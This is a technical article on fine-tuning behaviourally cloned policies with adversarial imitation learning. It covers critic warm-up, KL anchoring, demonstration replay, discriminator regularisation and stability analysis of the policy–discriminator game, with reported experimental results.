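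When the reward is learned, a critic trained only on demonstration returns will also be too optimistic, because the discriminator gives high rewards to expert pairs almost by definition. If each pair gets a reward of 4.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, every long demonstration has a return of about 460, and the critic will predict close to 460 everywhere, even for a robot that is about to fall over. *PIRLNav* (2023), which trains agents to find objects in buildings, likewise argues that in its own task a critic that sees only successful human demonstrations would be overly optimistic.

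*PIRLNav* therefore takes the second route, freezing the clone, collecting runs from it and training the critic on them until the critic's loss stops falling. The policy's learning rate then rises from zero to $1.5\times10^{-5}$ between 8 and 12 million steps, while the critic's falls from $2.5\times10^{-4}$ to the same value. Performance had dropped rapidly when fine-tuning began with a random critic, and the schedule improved the result. *PIRLNav* does not use a discriminator, but its procedure is easy to adapt to methods that do, because the runs collected for the discriminator's warm-up can also train the critic. The discriminator keeps changing after the warm-up, however, so the critic has to keep adjusting to it.

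How much this helps probably depends on what the critic estimates. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each policy change, the critic estimates the value of states, and the update to the policy depends largely on what followed each action in actual runs. Evaluating the clone covers the states that matter for the first updates. DDPG and its relatives also need the values of actions that a nearly deterministic clone never takes. For these algorithms it makes sense to add some noise to the clone's actions while collecting the runs, although none of these papers tests that.

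Preparing the critic is still less common than cloning the policy, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. The paper proposes pretraining both the policy and the critic from expert data before PPO begins.

### Keeping the policy near the clone

Small policy steps give the reward and critic networks time to improve, but they don't limit how far the policy can eventually move. A KL penalty towards the cloned policy limits that distance, which keeps a repeated critic error from adding up over rounds.

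The anchor limits improvement in the same way. Suppose the clone gives the right action a probability of only 0.1, and the critic correctly rates that action higher than the others by 1. With $\tau = 1$, the probability rises to 0.23 and stays there unless the critic's estimates change. If the penalty kept the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the clone, the probability would reach 0.69 after three rounds. The anchor suits a clone that is mostly right. If the clone is poor, the anchor should be weakened during training or left out.

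In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note that anchoring to a clone has worked well on various problems, but that it can average across different behaviours in the demonstrations. For example, if half of the expert's runs pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a bell-curve policy fitted to both will aim for the middle. A penalty towards that clone then pulls the learner into the obstacle, even when the reward clearly favours going around it.

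A penalty on the average divergence can also allow large changes on individual samples. The policy-gradient version of FAIL penalises the KL divergence from a reference model, but its training still collapsed after about 450 steps. Ma and colleagues found that a few samples with unusually high divergence were dominating the updates, so they excluded any sample whose divergence was more than two standard deviations above the batch average. Training then ran for 800 steps without collapsing, and the score for following prompts rose slightly, from 64.75 to 65.49.

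### Cloning with fine-tuning in mind

A cloned policy can imitate well and still be a bad starting point for fine-tuning, because it may have ruled out actions that fine-tuning needs. If a state appears only once in the demonstrations, ordinary cloning with a flexible policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. The KL-regularised update multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. A Gaussian policy never gives an action exactly zero density, but if its standard deviation is 0.05, an action 0.5 from the mean is ten standard deviations away, and the policy will never sample it in practice.

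Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, construct problems in which at least half of all small demonstration sets produce a clone that fine-tuning on its own runs can't bring up to the demonstrator's level. Their remedy is to make the policy less certain where the data are thin. With $A$ possible actions, $T(s)$ recorded visits to a state and $T(s,a)$ recorded uses of an action there, the two estimates are

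$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)=\frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)},\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

The second is the average of all possible demonstrator policies, each weighted by the probability it gives the data, assuming all policies were equally likely beforehand. With two actions and one visit to a state, this average gives the recorded action a probability of 2/3 and the other action 1/3. After 98 visits with the same action recorded each time, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

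The theoretical version mixes a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps the ordinary clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and still tries the demonstrator's actions often enough for fine-tuning to find them. Adding the same amount of random noise in every state is much less efficient. The noise also disturbs states where the clone is reliable, so it must be very weak to preserve performance.

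For continuous actions such as torques, the method trains several networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their predictions disagree in each state. It then adds noise of that size to the recorded actions and trains the policy on them by behavioural cloning, all without a simulator.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the new policy succeeded 23.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 22.2% for ordinary cloning. Wagenmaker and colleagues then collected 1,000 runs, trained a value function on them, and had the policy propose several actions at each step and take the one with the highest value. Success rose to 55.1% with the new policy and 33.1% with the ordinary clone. With uniform noise it was 43.1%, so about half of the new policy's advantage over the clone came from variety of any kind. On a physical arm putting toy corn in a pot, the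 same procedure succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 of 20 with ordinary cloning.

These results don't transfer directly to IRL, because all of the fine-tuning used a true success signal. A discriminator could learn to recognise the added noise as unlike the expert and penalise it, which would narrow the policy again. One test, on a simulated lifting task, also suggests that the benefit doesn't come from better exploration in general. Success was 29% when the new policy was used only to collect the runs, 83% when it was used only to propose actions at test time, and 68% when the ordinary clone was used for both. The advantage there came from having more actions to choose from, and standard GAIL doesn't choose among proposals. A broader policy should still help with two of the earlier problems, because its runs give the critic more information about alternatives and its larger width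 makes its gradients smaller.

### Replaying demonstrations during fine-tuning

The reinforcement-learning step can also use demonstrations alongside the learner's own runs. The critic then trains on the expert's actions, scored by the current reward, so it has to extrapolate less about good actions.

Ren and colleagues observe that a learner can waste most of its practice on policies that look nothing like the expert's. In their example, the environment is a branching tree with a reward at only one endpoint. With 20 binary choices there are about a million endpoints, and the learner may have to search them all. But it only needs to do as well as the expert, on average, rather than find the best policy for each reward the discriminator produces, and the demonstrations show which branches the expert took.

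Two algorithms build on this idea. HyPE trains the policy and critic on both expert and learner data. HyPER also learns a model of the environment and trains the policy in it, starting many runs from states the expert visited. On simulated walking robots, both approached the expert's performance with much less interaction than the alternatives, including IRL without replay and IRL with an added cloning loss. HyPER needed only 150,000 steps in the actual environment, while the other algorithms ran for a million. On a large maze for a four-legged robot, every earlier interactive method scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than plain cloning, and HyPER outperformed both.

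Orsini and colleagues tried replaying expert transitions in their large study and found only very minor gains. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, adding even one expert transition for every 256 from the learner significantly hurt performance.

| | Ren and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 64 runs on the walking robots | 11 runs, keeping every 20th pair on all tasks |
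| Mix of data | equal numbers of expert and learner runs in the basic algorithm | usually best with 16 to 64 learner transitions per expert one, where replay helped at all |
| Tasks | walking with random actions injected, and a large maze | standard walking tasks and a simulated hand |
| Comparison | against a handful of other algorithms | among well-performing configurations from a large search |

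The amount of data is probably important. At 1,000 steps per run, Orsini and colleagues had about 550 expert pairs, which a discriminator can easily memorise. It then gives those exact pairs higher rewards than almost identical behaviour from the learner, and replay trains the critic on the inflated rewards. Orsini and colleagues suspect this too. They also suggest that replay is most useful when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator gives some reward at every step. That is consistent with the results in the maze, where the difficulty is reaching useful states at all. It doesn't explain the gains on the walking robots, but the stronger baselines in the large search may have left less room for improvement there.

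Neither study replays demonstrations specifically to protect a cloned policy. A good clone already reaches many of the expert's states, so it should gain less from replay than a random policy would. With only a few demonstrations, it seems sensible to keep the share of expert data small and to check that the discriminator scores held-out expert pairs about as highly as the ones it trained on.

### Pretrained image and language models

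In large generative models, a cloned start seems to help a great deal. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX, an image generator, on 13,000 images from a stronger model, one for each prompt, a form of cloning that this field calls supervised fine-tuning. They ran the adversarial stage for 800 steps with and without this cloning first, and scored the results on UniGen-Bench, which measures how well images follow their prompts.

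| Prompt-following score | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.84 | 55.23 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.22 | 63.38 |

Adversarial training raised the cloned model's score by about 5 points, whereas on Hopper it destroyed the clone's performance. Skipping the cloning stage lowered the score by 8 points. Cloning first helped the model follow prompts but didn't improve visual quality, which scored slightly higher without it (11.28 against 11.17). These runs used a version of FAIL that passes the discriminator's gradient back through the image generator. The policy-gradient version, which is closer to GAIL, could collapse within roughly 100 steps if it started from the original model.

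*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence for language models that also take images as input. The model first clones about 1.37 million worked answers, then goes through an adversarial stage that trains it on its own answers, and finishes with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. The adversarial stage raised average accuracy after the final step by 4.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains come from the whole adversarial stage, so they don't show how much the cloned start contributed.

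They clone first to keep the discriminator from saturating. The original model's answers differ so much from the reference answers that a discriminator separates them trivially, and its scores stop being informative. Cloning narrows the gap, and they also warm up the discriminator on pairs of reference and model answers. They then leave out the KL penalty towards the clone during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to correct errors that cloning introduced.

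Saturation alone can't explain the contrast with Hopper, since a random Hopper policy is just as easy to tell from an expert and GAIL still learns from it. There are other differences, though. Neither the policy-gradient version of FAIL nor Wang and colleagues' method uses a learned critic. They generate several outputs for the same prompt and compare each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

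An untrained critic therefore can't push the policy in an arbitrary direction. The discriminators start from large pretrained networks, so they can detect relevant features after a short warm-up. Each attempt also starts from a prompt in the dataset and receives a score for the complete output, whereas a damaged Hopper policy makes the robot fall, which cuts short the runs the policy needs to recover.

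The starting points also differ. The Hopper experiments compared a cloned policy with a randomly initialised one, whereas FLUX is already a capable image generator before supervised fine-tuning, so both of its starting points are trained models. In the generative models, cloning may help mainly by bringing a capable model close enough to the expert for the discriminator's comparisons to be useful. No experiment has yet varied the critic, the discriminator's pretraining and the starting policy separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

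## Keeping the game between policy and discriminator stable

Good preparation gives fine-tuning a useful first reward, but the policy and the discriminator then keep changing in response to each other. If each network just follows its own gradient, they can circle the saddle point or drift away from it, even if they start near it.

### Why the two players circle

A simple example has one state, in which the expert always applies zero torque. The policy applies torque $\theta$, and the reward for any torque $a$ is $-\psi a$. The expert therefore receives 0 and the policy receives $-\psi\theta$, a difference of $\theta\psi$ in the expert's favour. The policy changes $\theta$ to decrease this difference, and the reward player changes $\psi$ to increase it. The saddle point is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the policy matches the expert and every torque receives the same reward.

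If both players update at the same moment with step size $h$, then

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta-h\psi,\qquad \psi_{\mathrm{new}}=\psi+h\theta$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}^2+\psi_{\mathrm{new}}^2=(1+h^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2)$$

Every step therefore increases the distance from the saddle. With $h=0.1$ the factor is about 1.005 per step, or 1.64 over 100 steps. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and 1,000 steps of 0.01 still increase the distance by 5%. The cause is a delay between the players. While $\theta$ is positive, $\psi$ rises and pushes $\theta$ down. When $\theta$ reaches zero, $\psi$ is near its largest value, so $\theta$ overshoots, and only then does $\psi$ start to fall.

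Alternating updates compute the reward player's step from the policy's new torque instead of its old one. The quantity $\theta^2+\psi^2-h\theta\psi$ then stays exactly constant, so $(\theta,\psi)$ goes round a nearly circular ellipse about once every 63 steps and never converges to the equilibrium.

A penalty on the reward does help. Subtracting $\tfrac{c}{2}\psi^2$ from the reward player's objective changes its update to $\psi_{\mathrm{new}}=\psi+h(\theta-c\psi)$, where the $-hc\psi$ term pulls $\psi$ slightly toward zero at every step. Each run in the table starts at $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$ and uses $h=0.1$.

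| Updates | Penalty weight $c$ | Distance from the saddle after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 0 | about 1 |
| Simultaneous | 1 | about 0.01 |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Simultaneous | 10 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the penalty is so strong that the reward barely changes with the policy's error, which leaves the policy little signal to learn from.

The important case for a cloned policy is $\theta=0$ and $\psi=1$, a perfect clone with an arbitrary initial reward. Without a penalty, simultaneous updates take the torque to about −1.08 within 16 steps. With the penalty at $c=1$, it still reaches −0.58 before it comes back. A warm-up that freezes the policy and trains only the reward wouldn't help without the penalty, because at $\theta=0$ the expert's lead is zero for any $\psi$, so the reward has no gradient. With the penalty, the warm-up reduces $\psi$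 by 10% per step. Warm-up and regularisation therefore work better together, at least in this small game.

The game is a simplified form of the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) use in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* to study generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, usually of images, against a discriminator. In the Dirac-GAN, all the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator's raw score for an input $x$ is $\psi x$. The usual classification loss replaces $\theta\psi$ with a curved function of it, which halves the slope at the saddle but does not stop the circling. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates move away from the saddle at any step size, unless they start exactly on it. They also prove that penalising the discriminator's squared gradient makes training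 converge if it starts near the saddle and the learning rate is small enough. The gradient of $\psi x$ with respect to $x$ is $\psi$, so the penalty here is $\tfrac{c}{2}\psi^2$.

Without a penalty, GAN training can fail to converge when the real data lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, though it can converge locally when the data fill that space. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so its state-action pairs lie on such a surface, and imitating it probably raises the same convergence problem. But the proofs assume that the generator receives exact gradients, which a policy in a simulator does not.

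### What imitation adds to an ordinary GAN

A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's slope, which shows how to change an image to make it look more real. In GAIL, the environment stands between the policy and the discriminator, and the algorithm usually can't differentiate through it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that the policy instead gets only a reward and has to find better actions by trying them. In the torque game, a Gaussian policy would have to estimate $\psi$ from sampled torques. A standard policy-gradient estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of 1.4 times the slope it estimates, even after subtracting the reward at the policy's mean. Averaging over many samples reduces this noise but takes more simulator steps.

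The critic adds a delay because the reward changes while the critic is learning, so its estimates partly reflect earlier rewards. The torque game can model this delay by having the policy follow an estimate $q$, which starts at zero and moves 10% of the way towards $\psi$ at each step. Without a penalty, the distance from the saddle grows 14-fold in 100 steps with the delay, compared with 1.64-fold without it. With $c=1$, 45% of the distance remains with the delay, compared with about 1% when the policy follows $\psi$ directly. A slow critic can therefore undo much of the benefit of a well-regularised discriminator, which is a reason to update the critic faster than the reward.

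Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, also attribute GAIL's instability to the interaction of three networks, which they say forces the policy to take small steps. They propose folding the discriminator's role into value learning, so that only two networks interact. In their reward objective, the target score for the learner's pairs is 0.5 instead of 0, which keeps the logarithm of the score from going to minus infinity.

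Many newer methods also reuse data from old policies. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) keeps earlier transitions in a replay buffer and trains its discriminator, critic and policy on them, which cut the number of environment steps by a factor of about 10 on average. But the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far, rather than with the current policy alone. Weighting the samples could correct for this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates very noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without them. They recompute every reward with the latest discriminator when they draw a transition from the buffer, so the critic never trains on outdated rewards.

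In the torque game, a reward player that reacts to a running average of past torques would add another delay and make the circling worse. Real discriminators, however, seem to benefit from old data. Orsini and colleagues got their best results with the largest buffers of learner data. *Right in the Right Way*, a 2026 paper on training language models with human demonstrations, also mixes recent and historical samples, to keep the discriminator from forgetting earlier failures that the policy could then cycle back to. The torque game doesn't show this benefit because its reward has only one parameter and so has nothing to forget.

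### The sign of the reward

Some tasks end early, as when Hopper falls over. Most implementations give zero reward after a run ends, so the sign of the learned reward matters. As before, $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner.

| Reward | $D=0.99$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.01$ | Built-in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log D$ (GAIL) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.6 | long runs |
| $\log(1-D)$ | −4.6 | −0.69 | −0.01 | short runs |
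| $\log(1-D)-\log D$ (AIRL) | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | short runs while the learner is easy to recognise |

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a variant of GAIL designed to recover a reusable reward. The GAIL reward is never negative, so in the Hopper task it rewards the agent for staying upright even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful. Good scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the reward captured the expert's behaviour.

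The same bias hurts when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both kinds of run, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for it and the reward is 0.69. The final move to the goal gets $D=1/3$ and a reward of 1.10, and the move back gets zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The move from 1 to 2 still makes up half of the steps if the policy loops more times, so the policy can keep earning 0.69 for that move on each lap.

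With a negative reward, a clone can learn to fail early. Suppose $D$ is 0.8 on everything a cloned Hopper does. The AIRL reward is then −1.39 per step, which adds up to about −139 over a long run but only −13 if the robot falls after ten steps. The policy update would favour falling, even though the clone was walking reasonably well.

DAC removes the bias by treating the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward, called an absorbing state. An extra input is 0 during the run and 1 after it ends, when all the other inputs are set to 0. If the expert rarely falls, the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with the learner. With $D=0.99$ there, falling after ten steps gives a total reward of about −429, so staying up is again the better option.

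Five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used have runs of variable length. On these tasks, the GAIL reward did much better than the others without absorbing states, but lost its advantage with them. This suggests that much of its success came from the reward's sign. A comparison of a cloned start with a random one should therefore treat the ends of runs the same way in both.

### Sensitivity to settings

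The reward is one of 57 settings that Orsini and colleagues varied in their large study. They began with a wide random search, removed values that were clearly poor, and then trained over 250,000 agents in a narrower search. For each value of a setting, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what someone could expect after choosing that value and trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

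The best learning rate for the discriminator depended strongly on how it was regularised. Without regularisation inside the network, the best rate was $10^{-6}$, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy and critic ($1\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$). Lowering it further did not help. With regularisers that act on the network's weights, activations or gradients, the learning rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate itself acts as a regulariser.

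Because of this interaction, testing gradient penalties at only one learning rate is misleading. The penalty will look essential at $10^{-4}$ but may look unnecessary at $10^{-6}$.

Observation normalisation, which rescales each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, often changed performance more than the choice of reward or reinforcement-learning algorithm. The task affected both whether normalisation helped or hurt and whether it was better to compute the scaling from the demonstrations or from the learner's own data. On Ant, the effect also varied with the regulariser. This is plausible because rescaling an input changes how steeply the discriminator can respond to the same physical movement.

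On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, well-tuned agents performed excellently without explicit discriminator regularisation. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand. Learning from recordings of people also required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than learning from recordings of trained agents. Only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had usable human data, so this result needs more testing. This difference matters for anyone with a cloned policy, because much of the evidence on hybrids comes from simulated experts.

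### Limiting the discriminator's slope

Most regularisers for the discriminator limit how sharply its output can change between similar inputs. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Kd$. A gradient penalty encourages this by adding

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(s,a)\|-g)^2\big]$$

to the discriminator's loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $g$ is a target slope. (Many implementations apply it to the raw score instead of the probability.) Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network. It divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. Two layers that stretch differences by up to 3 and 2 could together produce a slope of 6, but after normalisation the slope is at most 1, with the usual activation functions.

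The limit keeps the discriminator from memorising the demonstrations. If the raw score has a slope of at most 1 and an expert pair lies 0.1 away from a learner pair, their scores differ by at most 0.1. If $D$ is 0.5 for one pair, it is between 0.475 and 0.525 for the other, so the discriminator can't give nearly identical behaviour opposite rewards.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this also protects the critic. Their concern is that small differences in reward compound over a run. Suppose two runs start a distance $d$ apart, the gap between them changes by a factor $m$ at each step, and the reward has slope at most $K$. The difference in their returns is then at most

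$$Kd\sum_{t\ge 0}(\gamma m)^t=\frac{Kd}{1-\gamma m}\qquad\text{if }\gamma m<1$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $m=1$, the sum is 100 times $Kd$. If the gap grows by 1% per step, the sum is 10,000 times $Kd$. A reward with steep jumps can therefore make the return change so abruptly that a critic can't fit it. Even a smooth reward isn't enough when the robot itself amplifies small differences, because the sum can still be large.

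Blondé and colleagues go further and call the constraint necessary for the method to learn anything on their modest hardware. Orsini and colleagues later got excellent results without an explicit regulariser in every environment the two studies shared, and they point out that the earlier study used a single set of hyperparameters. In a revised version, Blondé and colleagues reply that methods such as dropout and weight decay also limit the slope indirectly. This explains why those methods work but not why unregularised agents do well on the easier tasks. The low learning rate might have kept the slope small there, though neither study measured that. A slope limit plausibly makes good settings easier to find, which matters a lot to someone who can't train thousands of agents.

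Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. Mescheder and colleagues show that training with a gradient penalty fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN when the target slope is 1, because the penalty keeps the discriminator steep even at the saddle point. In Orsini and colleagues' imitation experiments, however, a target of 1 was slightly better in most environments, and a target of 0 was clearly better only for hammering with human demonstrations. Exact convergence may therefore matter less in practice than a reward that stays informative.

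### Pulling the discriminator towards one half

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) use control theory in *C-GAIL*. Control theory studies how to steer a changing system to a desired state. In GAIL's desired state, the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator's output $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. They prove that GAIL with an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour, can't settle there. When $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, the discriminator's reward is the same everywhere, so only the entropy bonus still moves the policy.

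This result doesn't by itself explain oscillation. If the expert chooses between two actions in a single state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy bonus has a temperature of $\tau=0.1$, the game still has a resting point, with probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14. The bonus shifts the target slightly, and a smaller $\tau$ shifts it less. The circling in the torque game occurs without any entropy bonus.

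Their remedy adds a correction to each player's update. The discriminator's correction amounts to subtracting

$$\frac{k}{2}\big(D(s,a)-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

from its objective, on expert and learner pairs alike. If a pair is nine times as common under the learner, an ideal discriminator gives $D=0.9$. With $k=1$ the output falls to 0.86, and with $k=10$ to 0.62, so the reward reacts less strongly to the same difference. Luo and colleagues prove that the two corrections together bring the system to the desired state from a nearby start, in a simplified setting where each run lasts one step.

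The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. The practical algorithm therefore regularises only the discriminator, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee even in the one-step setting. They leave estimating the expert's policy to future work. A cloned policy is one such estimate, so someone who already has a clone could try using it to correct the policy, although the clone's errors would carry over into the correction.

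The Dirac-GAN shows another limit of C-GAIL, which restricts the discriminator's output but not its slope. If the learner's action is 0.1 away from the expert's, $D$ is close to 0.5 and the penalty almost vanishes. At that distance, the penalty with $k=1$ damps $\psi$ about 1,600 times less than a gradient penalty with $c=1$ would. C-GAIL should therefore help more against large swings than close to the expert.

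The experiments show much smaller swings. Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DAC and trained on five simulated robots with four demonstrations and five seeds. Training converged about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. On Ant, the range of oscillation shrank about tenfold, and the final score was 4,239 with a spread of 43, compared with 3,268 and a spread of 1,301 for DAC alone. On five Atari games, the penalty raised GAIL's average score on four, but on Pong both versions stayed near 0 while the expert scored 21.

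Stabilising the game brought the policy closer to the expert, but did not always raise its score. With a discriminator based on a diffusion model, the method scored 5,143 on Ant without the penalty and 4,206 with it, while the expert scored 4,228. Stabilising the game also adds little when cloning already works well. In another comparison, plain cloning matched or beat the penalised GAIL on four of five robots and fell clearly short only on Ant.

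### Changing how scores become rewards

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep the discriminator unchanged and search for a better function to turn its output into a reward. An ideal discriminator's output can be converted to the log-ratio $x=\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which is positive for state-action pairs that are more common under the expert than under the policy. GAIL's reward is $\log(1+e^x)$.

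A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, proposed new functions by combining existing ones. For each candidate, the search trained a policy on a small version of Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. The best functions went into the next generation. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

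and they call the resulting method DAIL, for discovered adversarial imitation learning.

| Log-ratio $x$ | GAIL reward | DAIL reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.87 |

DAIL's reward never exceeds 1, so a few very expert-like pairs can't dominate an update. The reward is also close to zero at $x=-2$, a value Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random policies. GAIL still gives some reward there, which they think adds noise. Two simpler S-shaped functions with the same bounds did worse than DAIL's, so the bounds don't fully explain its performance.

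Over 16 seeds, DAIL clearly beat four hand-designed rewards on two other small arcade games. On five simulated robots, it had a higher mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. DAIL's reward is always positive, so it favours long episodes, as GAIL's does. That may explain part of DAIL's lead over AIRL on the arcade games, where episodes can end early, but it doesn't explain the lead over GAIL.

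The gain depends on the discriminator's regulariser. These are average scores on three arcade games, including the one used in the search. A score of 1 is the expert's level.

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

With the best regulariser for each, DAIL leads by 0.96 to 0.85, a much smaller margin than in some individual rows. Spectral normalisation, the best choice in Orsini and colleagues' robot experiments, was the worst for GAIL here. Chirra and colleagues took their regulariser settings from that study, and these may not suit arcade games.

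The top row of the reward table shows a risk in using DAIL to fine-tune a clone. If the discriminator recognises nearly all of the clone's behaviour, DAIL's reward is even flatter than GAIL's and offers almost no direction for improvement. DAIL seems better suited to a clone that the discriminator can't easily recognise. Chirra and colleagues don't report tests that start from a cloned policy.

### Recent practice, and a stable run that failed

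Work from 2026 mostly combines these stabilisers. *ADP* (2026), which trains simulated humanoid robots to walk, uses a gradient penalty and a replay buffer. It also replaces the classification loss with a squared error, with target scores of +1 for reference motion and −1 for the learner's. A score of 3 on reference motion is penalised as much as a score of −1, so the discriminator can't reduce its loss by pushing scores beyond the targets.

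*Right in the Right Way* trains its discriminator at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and warms it up for 20 steps before updating the language model. It also uses a program to check the model's answers and trains the discriminator only on those that pass. The discriminator therefore can't identify the model's writing just by spotting wrong answers and has to find other differences from human writing. To refine a clone's gait, a robotics version might train the discriminator only on runs in which the robot stayed upright.

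Smooth training curves don't guarantee good imitation. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests GAIL on a table game in which a peg has to play a ball, using several stabilisers, including one that freezes the discriminator depending on its accuracy. Over about 5 million steps, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.68 and its accuracy between 55% and 60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% that random guessing would give. The policy played badly even though, by these measures, it was almost indistinguishable from the expert.

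Freezing a discriminator can keep its accuracy down without the policy improving. The discriminator in *KlaskTron-IL* also saw only one moment at a time, so it could miss differences in how a move unfolds. Probing it showed that its score depended consistently on the distance between the peg and the ball. It had correctly learned that the expert stays close to the ball, but that is not enough to play well. *ADP*'s discriminator looks at short windows of motion instead, and *KlaskTron-IL* suggests giving the discriminator a history of observations as the natural next step.

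## Training on both losses at once

Preparing the networks and stabilising the game both protect a cloned policy indirectly. A more direct method keeps the cloning loss in every policy update, so that each step also pulls the policy back towards the recorded actions. The policy then minimises

$$L(\pi)=\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\pi)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{AIL}}(\pi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the cloning weight, while the discriminator and critic train on their own losses as before.

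In the Lunar Lander experiments of Goecks and colleagues, keeping the cloning loss mattered more than pretraining. Their full method had an average score of 262 over training, compared with 253 without pretraining and −106 with pretraining but no cloning loss at any stage. Those runs used the task's true reward, which has a fixed scale. A learned reward changes as the discriminator trains, which makes $\alpha$ much harder to choose.

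### When the two losses agree

If there are unlimited demonstrations and the policy network can represent the expert exactly, the cloning loss and the adversarial loss are both lowest when the policy equals the expert's, except that an entropy bonus slightly shifts the minimum of the adversarial loss. Ignoring that shift, the expert's policy minimises the weighted sum for every $\alpha$, and the choice of weight affects only how fast training reaches it.

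With few demonstrations, the two losses can favour different policies. Suppose the expert's torques vary slightly at random, and in one recorded state the torque was 0.1 above the expert's average. Cloning treats that torque as correct, so the policy pushes too hard every time it passes through a similar state. The robot then tilts more often in its own runs than the expert did. A discriminator can detect the extra tilt and lower the reward, but the cloning loss still favours the recorded torque, so the policy that training produces depends on how the two losses are weighted.

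The disagreement is worse if the policy also learns the width $\sigma$ of its bell curve. A flexible network can pass through all 200 recorded torques exactly, and the cloning loss then falls without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ lowers the loss by 2.3 per torque, or 6.9 for Hopper's three torques. Any fixed $\alpha$ above zero therefore keeps pushing $\sigma$ towards zero on the memorised data. A minimum width or an entropy bonus prevents this.

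### Why a value of α doesn't transfer

The cloning loss is measured in log-probability, and its gradient for a given torque error is 100 times larger at $\sigma=0.1$ than at $\sigma=1$. The adversarial loss depends on the scale of the learned reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, the GAIL return over a long run is about 69 if the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, but about 1 if it outputs 0.99 everywhere.

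The influence of each loss depends on the size of its gradient as well as on $\alpha$. If both gradients have the same size and $\alpha=0.5$, cloning supplies half of the total. If the adversarial gradient then shrinks tenfold, cloning supplies 91%, with $\alpha$ unchanged.

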